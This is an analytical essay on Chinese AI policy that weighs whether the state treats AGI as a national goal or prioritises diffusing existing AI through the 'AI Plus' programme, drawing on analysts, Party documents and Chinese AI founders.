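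The phrase 发展路径 ("development path") does not specify whether general AI is the destination or the thing that is developing, so English translators have to decide. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, chose "pathways towards AGI development" in its newsletter *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), but warned that the Chinese term does not necessarily have the same connotations as the English one.

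### Central or secondary?

Johnson made the strongest case that AGI is central in an October 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation. In his account, the 2017 plan set general intelligence as a distant research aim, Xi made it a national priority in 2018, and cities and provinces then experimented with it. By 2025 AGI had become part of industrial strategy through an MIIT meeting in June and the AI Plus Opinions in August. Johnson argues that frontier research and deployment support each other. Deployment brings growth and legitimacy, and research breakthroughs free China from dependence on others. If he is right, the emphasis on applications is not evidence against an AGI goal.

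He is right that the Party wants more than applications. According to Xinhua's summary of the April 2025 session, Xi said that gaining an advantage in AI would require breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools. He also called for using the "new national system", the Party's term for concentrating state, laboratory and company resources on a chosen technology.

At the June 2025 meeting, which Johnson presents as the moment when AGI entered national industrial strategy, MIIT officials spoke of 通用大模型, "general-purpose large models", in contrast to models for particular industries. That term covers existing models such as Qwen and DeepSeek's, so its use does not show that AGI had become a goal. Johnson draws a similar conclusion from the AI Plus Opinions, citing "AGI-adjacent" items such as agents and scientific models. But the 70% and 90% targets measure how widely people use devices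 and agents, and officials could meet them with models no more capable than those of 2025. Johnson also writes that national policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the Chinese term for AGI, although he quotes the line of the 2017 plan in which it appears.

Johnson mostly shows that China's leaders want Chinese developers to reach the frontier. His quotations from national documents do not settle whether they also want AGI as a state goal. He deserves some credit as a forecaster, though, because five months after he said that AGI was moving from an implicit aim to an explicit one, the term appeared in the Five-Year Plan.

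Most other analysts read the mention of AGI in the 15th Five-Year Plan as a small step. In Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, Kendra Schaefer calls the wording cautious. She suggests that the leadership is not convinced that scaling up today's models is the only route to AGI, and may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. Concordia AI thinks the word "exploring" implies neither a near date nor confidence in one method, and considers the plan largely a continuation of AI Plus. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts the country's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Sheehan's account of AI Plus as a plan for diffusion fits the same view.

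The best evidence for this reading is that the planners used the language of mobilisation for other technologies but not for AGI. They called for "extraordinary measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" in chips, industrial machine tools, advanced instruments, basic software, new materials and biomanufacturing, whereas for AGI they wrote "explore". An article in Study Times, the Central Party School's newspaper, said that extraordinary measures could include new ways of organising work and new policy tools, and gave American and European chip subsidies as examples.

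Schaefer calls the 2026 clause the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The 2017 line uses the same Chinese term, so this is true only if the term meant general-purpose AI in 2017. If it meant AGI both times, national planners mentioned AGI in 2017, did little about it, and came back to it nine years later. Either way, the 2026 wording is a modest change.

A short phrase can still have large effects. Five-Year Plans shape budgets and officials' incentives, and Chinese local governments tend to act on signals before details arrive. In 2023 the Politburo gave general AI one sentence, and within weeks the city of Beijing was organising compute and data for it. A province that wants attention could respond to the 2026 clause in the same way. If the pattern holds, most of the resulting projects will be large models and applications with "general AI" in the title,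 as in Anhui.

Officials and advisers also differ in how they talk about AI. Gao Wen, a scientist who runs a laboratory, wrote in People's Daily in February 2025 that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI, and called AI a "strategic commanding height" in competition between great powers. His article, *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in a series on Xi's thought. Ding Xuexiang, who heads the Party's commission on science and technology, has said that China will not "blindly follow trends" or join in unrestrained international competition. Ding's words are the better guide to policy, because he has authority over the state's research money and Gao would benefit from a larger programme. However, Ding was also addressing a foreign audience.

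Chinese planners have made AGI a subject for research, but it lacks the usual signs of a state goal. No published national document names an agency responsible for achieving it, sets a target date or defines what would count as success.

### Could there be a hidden programme?

Published documents cannot rule out a secret, central AGI project like the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the atomic bomb. Their discussion of AI in factories and hospitals might be a cover for one, but some traces of such a project would be hard to hide.

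A secret AGI project would need chips and electricity. ChinaTalk's Skeptic cites an estimate that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, mostly spread over small clusters that were often underused. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips would have taken about a tenth of that supply, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance would have noticed the shortage. If each chip, with its cooling and networking, drew 1.5 kilowatts, the cluster would draw 150 megawatts day and night. Satellites could show the buildings and substations, but an ordinary commercial data centre might look the same.

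Recruitment would be a better clue. A serious AGI project would have to hire many of the best researchers from a few companies and universities, and their colleagues would see them leave or stop publishing. The closest thing on record is the report that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. That would also fit the simpler aim of stopping foreign companies from hiring them or learning their methods.

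A programme would also need a budget. The largest published sum, Bank of China's trillion yuan over five years, comes to about $28 billion a year, but the bank intends it for robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as AI. ChinaTalk compares it with the $100 billion a year planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project in the United States. A government could hide some of the money in military or security budgets, which outsiders cannot inspect.

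Chan proposes three tests of whether the Chinese government is racing to AGI. A government doing so would import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could, but in early 2026 the Chinese government was still weighing imports against the interests of domestic chipmakers. It would also bring compute under central control, but Chan saw no sign of the state taking over the data centres of Alibaba or Tencent. The national computing network is a long-term project to make better use of scattered machines, not an attempt to centralise control of them. Finally, a government racing to AGI would tell leading developers to stop publishing their models, but Chinese officials promote open-weight releases.

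Of the three, the choice about chips is the strongest evidence, because turning down available compute would slow any AGI project. But a government that expected the race to last fifteen years might accept a slower start so that its own chipmakers could grow. Open release is weaker evidence, since a country that is behind has less to protect and gains users by giving models away. Chan's tests count against a sprint, but a patient programme could produce the same results.

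Chan also argues that the secrecy makes little sense. Chinese executives often speak about AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has used the Chinese term for a system with human-level abilities and said that AI would improve itself beyond that point. In January 2026 a think tank under MIIT discussed AGI openly in a report, and several public institutes have "general AI" in their names, including one in Beijing that looks for routes other than large language models. A government that wanted to hide its interest would probably have silenced some of them, and it would not have put the phrase in the Five-Year Plan.

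A milder version of the suspicion, close to Johnson's view, is that the state supplies chips, power and customers while private companies work towards AGI on their own account and officials avoid the word. This would involve no secret laboratory and leave no distinctive evidence, because it would look exactly like China's existing industrial policy. AGI would then be the companies' goal, and the state would be willing to benefit if they succeeded.

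ChinaTalk's editors concluded in early 2025 that there was no effort to pool national resources for AGI, and Chan reached a similar view in February 2026. Both relied on public statements and visible policy, and neither describes searching procurement records, satellite images or researchers' movements. Their evidence therefore shows only that any central programme has left no obvious signs.

Since Chan wrote, state-owned telecoms companies have bought shares in DeepSeek, planners have been trying to control where data centres go, and MIIT has supported much larger clusters. Each change has an ordinary explanation: a large funding round, wasteful building by local governments, and the growing compute needs of all AI developers. The state has not taken over a company's computers in any of these cases, and Liang still holds about two-thirds of DeepSeek.

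## The case for putting applications first

Some people think China's leaders are right to devote a whole programme to AI Plus and only half a sentence to AGI. They want public money and officials' attention to go mainly to using existing AI in China's existing industries. They object to the state organising itself around a goal that nobody can define or date, though most are fine with DeepSeek or Alibaba training better models.

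### An ageing country with a lot of factories

China's population has fallen four years in a row, and the number of people over 60 is nearly as large as the whole US population, as VandeHei (2026) notes in *Inside China's mind on AI*. Births won't reverse the decline soon, because a population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself and China's rate was 1.0 in 2024, according to Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative*. For four decades China grew through cheap labour, exports, migration to the cities and a housing boom. Trivium argues that this model is finished, yet the leadership still wants GDP to grow by an average of at least 4.5% a year through 2035.

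With fewer workers, growth has to come from each worker producing more. If the workforce shrinks by 0.5% a year, output per worker has to rise by about 5% a year for the economy to grow by 4.5%. In the Shanghai government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), Xu Qiang, head of the State Information Center, a government research body, predicts that AI Plus will raise total factor productivity, a broader measure of how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Kong and Li (2026), in *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"*, also connect China's spread of AI with its efforts to manage the slowdown.

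China has a great deal of industry to improve. More than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went there, and a saving of a few per cent is worth more in a country that makes so much. 香港01's *8歲也能寫APP* (2026) reports Baidu's claim that its Famou system raised productivity by 6.31% by allocating 404 jobs among 82 injection-moulding machines. This is a single, self-reported example, but it is the kind of gain this camp has in mind, and it didn't require AGI.

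### Jeffrey Ding's theory of diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he criticises the "leading sector" theory, which holds that a country pulls ahead by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries. That theory implies that governments should cultivate brilliant inventors and the best laboratories.

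Ding thinks a country pulls ahead by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computers, through its whole economy, because nearly every industry can use it and no country can easily keep all the inventions to itself. Spreading it requires many engineers who know the technology well enough to adapt it to a bakery or a shipyard.

A mediocre AI system in wide use can add more to the economy than a superb one in limited use. In a hypothetical example, a superb system that raises productivity by 20% in firms producing 2% of the country's output would raise total output by 0.4%, while a mediocre one that raises productivity by 5% in firms producing 40% of output would raise it by 2%.

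Ding's evidence comes from past industrial revolutions. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he argues that Britain industrialised faster than France and the Netherlands because iron machinery gradually spread through its entire economy, though people usually associate its industrial revolution with cotton mills.

Jeffrey Ding treats Japan as a cautionary case in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*. In the late twentieth century, Japan was strong in semiconductors and consumer electronics, and many commentators expected it to threaten American economic leadership. Its productivity growth then stalled in the 1990s. Japan's total factor productivity grew as fast as America's in the industries that made information technology, but Japan fell far behind in the industries that used it heavily. Ding also doubts that China's lead in electric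 cars will do much for its long-term growth. He points out that advances in AI improve electric cars, but not the other way around.

*The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) argues that people who call China a science and technology superpower pay too much attention to its inventions and too little to how poorly it spreads them. China's low use of cloud computing fits this view. Supporters of AI Plus can accept Ding's argument and still say that China should work hardest on diffusion because that is where it is weakest.

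More encouragingly, more than 30% of manufacturers above the government's size threshold had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to newer industry ministry data in China Daily. But a factory might count as an adopter with only one smart camera or chatbot, and the figure excludes small firms, which Ding thinks centralised campaigns reach poorly.

His theory also rests on only three industrial revolutions, and in none of them could the new technology do research. If AI systems come to do much of the work of inventing their successors, a lead in invention might last longer than it did with electricity, though there is no historical case to test this against.

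### Nobody knows what AGI is or when it will come

In *China-US AGI Development Should Not Be Framed as a Simple Binary Opposition* (2026), Lu Chuanying, a vice dean at Tongji University in Shanghai, argues that most definitions of AGI come from companies and engineers, without academic consensus, and that their forecasts of its arrival are generally too optimistic. He expects deep long-term problems if investors keep investing heavily in chips and no breakthrough follows. He still thinks governments should guide the choice of technical approach to AGI and coordinate resources, and that the American and Chinese paths may converge.

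Chinese legislators seem to have lost enthusiasm for making AGI a national goal. At the 2023 session of the National People's Congress and its advisory body, some delegates cheered for an AGI "moonshot". A year later, most saw it as a distant goal that had little to do with China's economic reality, according to a ChinaTalk passage quoted in *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025).

Robin Li, the head of Baidu, is the best-known businessman who favors putting applications first. In May 2024, according to NBC Connecticut's *Elon Musk predicts smarter-than-humans AI in 2 years*, he told a conference in Paris that AGI was more than ten years away and that nobody knew how to achieve it. Models have improved so much since then that his forecast is poor evidence of when AGI will arrive. But his main argument, which is about where the money is made, doesn't depend on that forecast.

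At a Baidu event in November 2025, the company's head, Robin Li, said the AI industry had been an unhealthy pyramid in which chipmakers took most of the value. In a healthy industry, he said, models would create ten times as much value as chips, and applications a hundred times as much, according to am730's *百度李彥宏回應AI泡沫質疑* (2025). He gave no evidence for those multiples. A year later, at a business summit in Shenzhen, he said that AI creates real value only when people use it, according to ПРАЙМ's *Глава Baidu рассказал, в чем заключается реальная ценность ИИ* (2026). His example was robotaxis, which he called about ten times safer than cars with human drivers. Baidu runs a robotaxi service, so Li was also describing his own business plan.

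The argument from uncertainty has a gap. If nobody knows when AGI will come, it may come early as well as late. A government that expected to lose a great deal by being late could reasonably pay for AGI research as insurance, even at poor odds. OODA Loop's *China Has a Different Vision for AI. It Might Be Smarter*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the risk of China falling far behind in the century's most consequential technology.

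Supporters of applications have two replies. One, found in the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, is that being slightly behind does little harm because models are becoming interchangeable commodities. That depends on whether followers lose out, which is disputed. The better reply is that AI Plus is useful whether or not they do, because a factory that has installed sensors, cleaned up its data and trained its engineers can switch to a better model whenever one appears.

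### What frontier training costs, and why 01.AI gave it up

Chinese developers have less money and fewer good chips than their American rivals, and whatever they use for frontier training is not available for anything else. Lin Junyang, who led technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that American compute might be ten to a hundred times China's (translated by ChinaTalk in *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026).

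This trade-off applies only to some chips. Frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips connected in one place. The scattered, half-empty data centres that local governments built can't be used for that, but they can run a trained model for a hospital or a tax office, so using them for AI Plus takes nothing away from frontier developers. The conflict is over the best clusters, which companies need both to train new models and to serve existing customers.

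Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, founded 01.AI in 2023 to build large language models, and within eight months investors valued it at more than $1 billion. In January 2025 the company moved most of the people who trained its models to Alibaba Cloud and stopped pursuing both the largest models and AGI, according to 虎嗅网's *零一万物放弃基座模型预训练* (2026). Lee later explained in 虎嗅网's *对话李开复* (2026) that building base models was a "resource war" that only a few companies would survive. He had treated the decision as an ordinary business question, asking how much money it would take to come first and how likely that was.

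Lee also partly credits DeepSeek with changing the economics of training. He thinks only a few companies with practically unlimited resources can still build models from scratch, according to Semafor's *Chinese startup founded by AI pioneer eyes potential IPO*. But 01.AI gave up its team in the same month that DeepSeek released R1, so R1 was probably not the only reason it did so.

01.AI now adapts open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu to a client's needs, adds software that organises the client's data, and usually installs everything on the client's own servers, according to 聯合新聞網's *李開復旗下零一萬物啟動上市前融資 力拚2027年赴港IPO*. Its Chinese customers include local governments in Wuhan and Neijiang that are carrying out AI Plus. Orders grew from about 500 million yuan in 2025 to 1.5 billion by May 2026, but only about half of the 2025 orders had become revenue.

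This is good evidence that most firms can't afford frontier training, but weaker evidence that applications are an easy business in China. Lee says Chinese clients are harder to win than foreign ones, and about half of 01.AI's business is now abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*). He complains that Chinese companies are used to taking the lowest bid. He also says many firms installed DeepSeek's model and then found that nobody used it, because it was like a clever new graduate who knew nothing about the company.

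Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who spoke at the same Beijing conference as Lin, agreed that American businesses are more willing to pay for such software and said many Chinese teams therefore go abroad. Several of 01.AI's rivals, including Zhipu and Moonshot, kept training their own models.

### What Schmidt and Xu told Americans

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Selina Xu, who researches China and AI for his family office, warned in *Silicon Valley needs to get over its obsession with superhuman AI* (2025) that American companies were so fixated on AGI that they neglected uses for the AI they already had. They described Chinese villages where farmers compete to improve AI tools for the harvest, and asked why American farmers had no such contests.

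Much of their case resembles Ding's. They wrote that engineers had built the modern internet by 1983 but it did not reshape business until the early 2000s, and that smartphones changed the world when cheap, adequate ones reached villagers and street vendors. They also cited a 2025 survey by a leading academic society for AI, in which more than three-quarters of 475 respondents thought current approaches were unlikely to lead to a breakthrough. The survey is out of date as a guide to what models can do.

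In one poll, 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, against 32% of Americans. Schmidt and Xu also think Chinese people are more optimistic because they see useful applications around them. That is plausible, but the poll doesn't establish it. People in China may also trust technology more because their incomes have grown quickly, or because the state controls much of the news they read.

The article ends with "We need to pursue both," although readers sometimes take it as a case against AGI research. The United States can follow that advice more easily than China because it has more compute. Researchers at CSET agreed with the criticism of Silicon Valley but thought Schmidt had missed that the Chinese state also supports work on AGI, by several routes at once. In their view, leading Chinese scientists see no contradiction between that work and practical uses.

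In October 2026, Schmidt still thought China was winning the AI race. He estimated that its models were about six months behind American ones but expected their low prices to attract users around the world, according to 世界新聞網's *Google前執行長：儘管技術落後美六個月 但中國正贏得AI大戰*. He reportedly owns about 1% of Anthropic, an American developer that competes with those models.

### Could AI make China poorer in customers?

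Zhou Tianyong, an economist and former deputy director of the research office at the Central Party School, argued in a September 2026 essay that the economic argument for AI is fundamentally wrong. China already has more industrial capacity than its consumers can use. Machinery and electricity made mass production possible, he argues, whereas AI mainly cuts the cost of labour, equipment and premises, so every yuan a company saves this way is a yuan less in somebody's wages, sales or rent. James Farquharson published the essay in translation.

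Suppose a factory becomes more productive by using AI and saves 10 million yuan a year in wages. If its workers used to spend 80% of that money and the owner spends 30% of it, household spending falls by 5 million yuan, because the workers spend 8 million less and the owner spends 3 million more. According to Zhou, AI leads to growth only if it creates more income than it destroys.

He doesn't expect redistribution to fill the gap, because owners won't share their gains voluntarily and the government already has to pay for debts, pensions and healthcare. Retraining everyone quickly is unrealistic, and reforming the distribution of income could take decades. He would rather the government lift restrictions on business and give farmers and migrants tradable land rights.

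The example leaves out what the owner does with the other 7 million yuan. If he builds another workshop, or competition forces him to cut prices, much of the lost spending returns. A summary of Caixin Global's *Beijing's Plan to Unlock AI's Economic Potential* (2025) also argues that AI changes which jobs exist more than it changes the unemployment rate. Ageing should help too, because many of the workers AI might replace are about to retire. But youth unemployment is 19%, and a retiring welder doesn't necessarily leave a job that a young graduate wants or can do.

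The state can also slow the replacement of workers. Chief Organizer's *A Tech Turncoat on AI Boom* (2026) summarises a July 2026 article by Schmidt and Xu. The article described Chinese court rulings that employers may not dismiss people just to replace them with AI, and a halt to new licences for autonomous vehicles. Such limits answer part of Zhou's worry, but they also reduce the productivity gain that AI Plus is meant to produce. The halt affects robotaxis, Robin Li's favourite example.

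But Zhou objects to any plan that relies on technology to revive growth, so his argument does not support an AGI programme. AI that could do most people's jobs would take away more wages than inspection cameras do.

### Officials and their targets

Ding agrees with the aim of AI Plus but doubts the method. He thinks central direction can work for something like high-speed rail, where the state builds one network. But a general-purpose technology has to reach millions of small and medium-sized businesses with different needs, and he believes only market forces do this well. He notes that the Soviet Union could invent but lacked the decentralised markets that spread inventions quickly. He expects China to be worse at adopting AI the more it returns to development led by the Party.

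One reason to share Ding's worry is that local governments rushed to build data centres. Another is that 01.AI's orders come largely from a few big government and corporate clients, rather than the small firms he has in mind.

Supporters of AI Plus can reply that companies still choose their products and compete to sell them, and that, as Sheehan believes, earlier campaigns probably sped up the industry despite the waste. They can add that an AGI target would have the same fault in a worse form, because nobody could check whether a province had met it. A failed AI Plus project at least leaves the factory with its sensors and data.

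### Agents and the frontier

Robin Li said in May 2026 that AI companies had moved from competing on model intelligence to competing on how well their agents carried out work. This shift seems to favour applications, though agents still depend heavily on the quality of the underlying model. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. A small improvement in the model can make an agent usable, so a company that sells agents has a strong reason to want a frontier model.

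Baidu's Famou is an example of how industrial applications and AI research overlap. Baidu markets Famou for scheduling factories and ports, and says it also came first on nine of the 15 hardest tasks in MLE-Bench, a test of how well AI systems do machine-learning engineering. If so, a product for factory managers can also do part of an AI researcher's job.

China's State Council expects demand for new applications to lead to scientific breakthroughs, according to CSET's translation of its AI Plus Opinions. Some Chinese scientists go further and think robots that learn from the physical world are the most likely route to an early form of AGI. On that view, putting applications first is also a way of doing frontier research.

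Li thinks companies are held back more by how they are organised than by their models. In a November 2026 speech reported in 聯合新聞網's *百度李彥宏：AI發展「下一幕」是智慧組織、重新設計新廠房* (2026), he said that bosses ask him why they spend more and more on AI while revenue and profit stay flat. He answered that they had replaced the motor without redesigning the factory. Many factory owners made the same mistake with electricity. They swapped a steam engine for one large electric motor and gained little, and the bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. If Li is right, a better model would not help most Chinese firms much until they changed how they work.

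Still, someone has to train the models these firms use. 01.AI could stop developing frontier models because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu continued to develop them and published their work, and it would be in trouble if they stopped. The case for putting applications first is therefore much stronger as advice to the government about what to organise than as advice to every Chinese developer.

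## The case for competing at the frontier and making AGI a national goal

Companies like 01.AI can sell applications because other Chinese firms train the models, and most founders of those firms say they are aiming for AGI. The case for pursuing AGI has two versions. In the company-led version, firms use their own money and judgement, and the government removes obstacles. In the state-led version, the government adopts AGI as a goal and concentrates money, chips and researchers on it.

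### What the founders say they are building

Liang Wenfeng funded DeepSeek in its first years with money from its parent fund, High-Flyer. He complained that Chinese investors wanted quick returns and hesitated to back real innovation, according to ChinaTalk. An engineer at a large Chinese technology company, identified only as H, offered an explanation in an interview for the afraw newsletter's *Topology of "China AI"*. He said foreign investors know roughly what to fund because OpenAI set the benchmark, whereas Chinese investors are following, have no common standard and try various second-best approaches. When DeepSeek broke through, he said, these investors thought they had found a direction, then realised that nobody could repeat it. H counts Liang among a small group of founders driven by a technical mission rather than a gap in the market. H is a single anonymous source, but his account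 fits Liang's complaint.

Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), has said that his company must plan for AGI on the basis of large models and aim to lead the world. He has also said that its research covers superintelligence and "superalignment", which means keeping AI systems under human control even when they are far more capable than people. In July 2026 he told employees that the company would spend two years on a "Touch High Project" to build AI systems that can improve themselves, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026). He also promised billions of dollars for safety, including research into how AI systems reach their decisions, a very large promise for a start-up that went public only in early 2026.

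Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Taken literally, this makes the company's Kimi chatbot a way of paying for research. Moonshot still needed outside money, and by early 2025 it had raised about $1 billion from Alibaba.

Alibaba's Eddie Wu makes the most commercial argument. He says AGI is the company's ultimate goal and would be able to do more than 80% of what people can do. He reasons that because wages make up half of the world's output, AGI would create the world's largest industry.

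Wu's reasoning is loose, because 80% of human abilities is not 80% of wages, and competition would push the price of machine work far below the wage it replaces. But his conclusion holds even under much more conservative assumptions. If AGI did a tenth of the world's paid work, and its sellers charged a tenth of the wage, they would earn 0.5% of world output, or more than $500 billion a year. In early 2025, Alibaba planned to spend 380 billion yuan over three years on cloud and AI infrastructure, about $17.5 billion a year. A company that believes Wu's numbers doesn't need a government to tell it to invest. The revenue Wu predicts would also come from the same wages that Zhou Tianyong worries workers will lose.

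Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent, said in June 2026 that his personal goal was to establish "a long-term AGI organization" in China. He thought it would need foundational knowledge, products and frontier exploration, according to a CNBC report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). He was speaking on stage with the head of Tencent's cloud business, at an event that Tencent organised with local authorities. A senior Beijing official opened the event.

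### Liang's meetings with Li Qiang and Xi Jinping

In early 2025, within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough, Liang met Premier Li Qiang and then Xi Jinping. ChinaTalk's Believer rightly treats the meetings as serious state recognition, but it is less clear that they had anything to do with AGI.

Li reportedly discussed the government's annual work report with Liang and others. The March report included the "extensive application" of large models, a mention of AI phones and computers, and AI Plus, which was also in the previous year's report. It offered no support for AGI, if Liang had asked for any. At Xi's meeting, the most prestigious seats went to hardware companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD. ChinaTalk's Skeptic thinks the event's main message was that the crackdown on technology companies had ended.

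Seating plans are weak evidence, and nobody outside the room knows everything Liang said. Still, he visibly gained political safety, which the company-led version needs, though that may not last. In 2013 an earlier premier, Li Keqiang, praised Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, for creating jobs, and regulators later cracked down on Alibaba.

### Security, dependence and rivalry

The state-led case draws on three worries that advocates usually voice together. Each of them supports a different policy.

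One worry is security. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed threats from AI to the Party's rule, critical infrastructure, data and the military, especially if foreign adversaries exploited the technology. Chinese officials had already been alarmed when Anthropic released Mythos, a system that finds software flaws automatically, and had pushed domestic companies to match it. Z.ai said in August that it had done so. In that case officials could tell companies what to aim for because the capability already existed in an American product, but they couldn't do that with AGI.

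Another argument is that China depends on American suppliers. A 2025 article in the state-run Huanqiu accused the United States of seeking a monopoly over the whole industry, from chip design to model training. This is a good reason to make chips at home, and the Five-Year Plan already calls for "extraordinary measures" to do so. It is a reason to pursue AGI only if America could withhold AGI itself.

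Great-power rivalry is the most direct argument for an AGI goal. China-US Focus describes AGI as the ultimate goal of innovation under the American approach, and DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* reports a growing sense among China's leaders that the United States intends to race towards AGI. At a Washington event described by Rinehart, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University said that if he were Xi and had listened to the American laboratories, he would find even a slight American lead nearly intolerable.

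Li Shushu and Yang Guoliang (2025), of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, studied OpenAI's Stargate project in a paper for the Ministry of Science and Technology, *美国“星际之门项目”对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示*. They interpret Stargate as an attempt to combine government, companies and researchers to speed up AGI and secure American dominance. They expect China to face a tighter technology blockade and a harder fight for talent. In response, they recommend familiar policies: more research money, work on core technologies, closer ties between AI and industry, and efforts to bring scientists home. Stargate is mainly a private investment, so copying it would mean letting companies lead the building.

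Gao Wen's People's Daily article of February 2025 comes closest to an official case for being first. In the full Chinese text, which the website Laoyaoba reposted, he wrote that strong AI would be disruptive everywhere and that whoever broke through first would control future development. He thought large models would remain the main route to AGI for the foreseeable future. He called for using the new national system to develop core technologies, replacing foreign chips, and joining the country's data centres into one computing network.

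Yet Gao placed strong AI in "the longer-term future" and set no date or budget for AGI. He also endorsed AI Plus, open-source models and a leading role for companies. He has direct experience of dependence, because the US Entity List restricts what American companies may sell to his Pengcheng Laboratory.

Yu Xiaohui heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT. In a May 2026 article in Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal, he wrote that AI was moving from "passive training" to "self-evolution" and that winning the strategic initiative was essential. The "commanding heights" he refers to, quoting the Central Committee, are in industrial applications rather than AGI, though his language sounds like a call to race for it. He expects China's full range of factories to create demand for AI and to produce data that improve the models.

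He also argued that making models bigger still improves them, but with diminishing returns, so efficiency matters more. The best developers now update their models every few weeks instead of every few months. He wrote that leading Chinese firms often match or surpass key technologies within one or two of these cycles.

### The moonshot proposals, and why they faded

Delegates made the best-known proposals for a national AGI programme at the March 2023 "Two Sessions", the annual meetings of the National People's Congress and a separate advisory body. ChatGPT had come out just over three months earlier. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’* collects several of the proposals, and Nancy Yu's *Two Sessions on AI* covers the following year's meetings.

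| Delegate | Year | What he asked the state to do | His position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu Songchun | 2023 | Make AGI a project like "Two Bombs, One Satellite", with research, industry and funds under domestic control | Director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence |
| Zhou Hongyi | 2023 | Pair large companies with research institutes, as Microsoft works with OpenAI; support national open-source projects | Founder of the cybersecurity firm 360 |
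| Kou Gang | 2023 | Start emergency research projects on large models; link the country's computing centres | Professor at a finance university |
| Liu Qingfeng | 2023 and 2024 | Build public platforms for compute and data; in 2024, make AGI part of AI Plus | Head of iFlytek, a partly state-owned speech-recognition company |
| Zhang Yunquan | 2024 | Pool scarce compute to train "sovereign" models | Researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences |

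"Two Bombs, One Satellite" was the Mao-era programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. Zhu compared AGI's influence to that of an atomic bomb in information technology. He expected it to disrupt the military, industry and the governing of society, and called it an "ace in the hole" for whichever country built it first. He also compared budgets, saying that Microsoft had put more than $3 billion into OpenAI and planned another $10 billion, and that the United States had invested over $2 billion in university laboratories working on AGI.

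Zhu and Liu explicitly argued for AGI, but Zhou and Kou mainly asked for help with large models, so "AGI moonshot" describes only part of the 2023 proposals. Most of the delegates also had something to gain. Zhu's institute would be an obvious place to run an AGI programme, and Liu wanted models to run on Chinese hardware when iFlytek was already advertising a model trained entirely on Chinese hardware.

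The enthusiasm had mostly faded by March 2024. Li Qiang had just put AI Plus into the government work report, and most delegates framed their proposals around it. Zhou, who had wanted a Chinese Microsoft and OpenAI, now said China needed more time to catch up in general models but could find its own path in applications.

Liu held out, calling AGI a "must-win" in the rivalry with the United States. He estimated that iFlytek could match GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, within six months. He said GPT-5 might then widen the gap to over a year, but that China could close it in one or two years if it organised its compute, data and training well. In September 2026 researchers at Chinese laboratories told the Wall Street Journal that they were still months or more behind. This doesn't refute Liu, because the state never organised resources the way he wanted.

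Zhang made the most practical case for concentrating resources. He said that hundreds of competing models had scattered the country's compute, that many companies were repeating low-level work on foreign open-source models, and that China might face sanctions if it fell behind. He wanted the state to form teams like those of the Two Bombs, One Satellite program, and thought there was little time left.

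By 2025 even Zhu had turned to another subject, the shortage of AI teachers. He planned a proposal on training AI specialists because universities had rushed to open AI institutes and then struggled to find deans and teachers, according to Newsgd (2025). At the same session, many delegates offered ideas for AI Plus, according to Xinhua's *'AI Plus' discussions add futuristic vibes to political gatherings* (2025).

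The change probably had several causes. Delegates have little power to make law and tend to follow the government's priorities. DeepSeek had also just come close to the frontier without a national programme, which made the need for one less obvious. According to ChinaTalk, the excitement over DeepSeek went into products from WeChat to air conditioners.

The state also adopted part of what the delegates wanted. Xi's call in April 2025 to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software is close to Liu's request for domestic hardware and software platforms. Plans for a national computing network and larger clusters address Kou's and Zhang's complaints about scattered compute.

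At Davos in January 2026, Gong Ke, a former president of Nankai University, said the AI Plus document leaves out AGI because the government puts more weight on getting AI into use, though it understands why AGI matters, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* (2026). The whole story calls for some caution because the texts of the proposals are not public. Outsiders know them through the Chinese press, which may also have lost interest in AGI.

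### The premises

None of these advocates lays out the argument step by step, but a state AGI programme makes sense only if three claims are true:

1. AGI is near enough to plan for.
2. The first country to reach it gains a lasting advantage.
3. Companies and investors will put too little into it by themselves.

The argument also assumes that a state programme would do better than the companies, which depends on how well such programmes have worked before.

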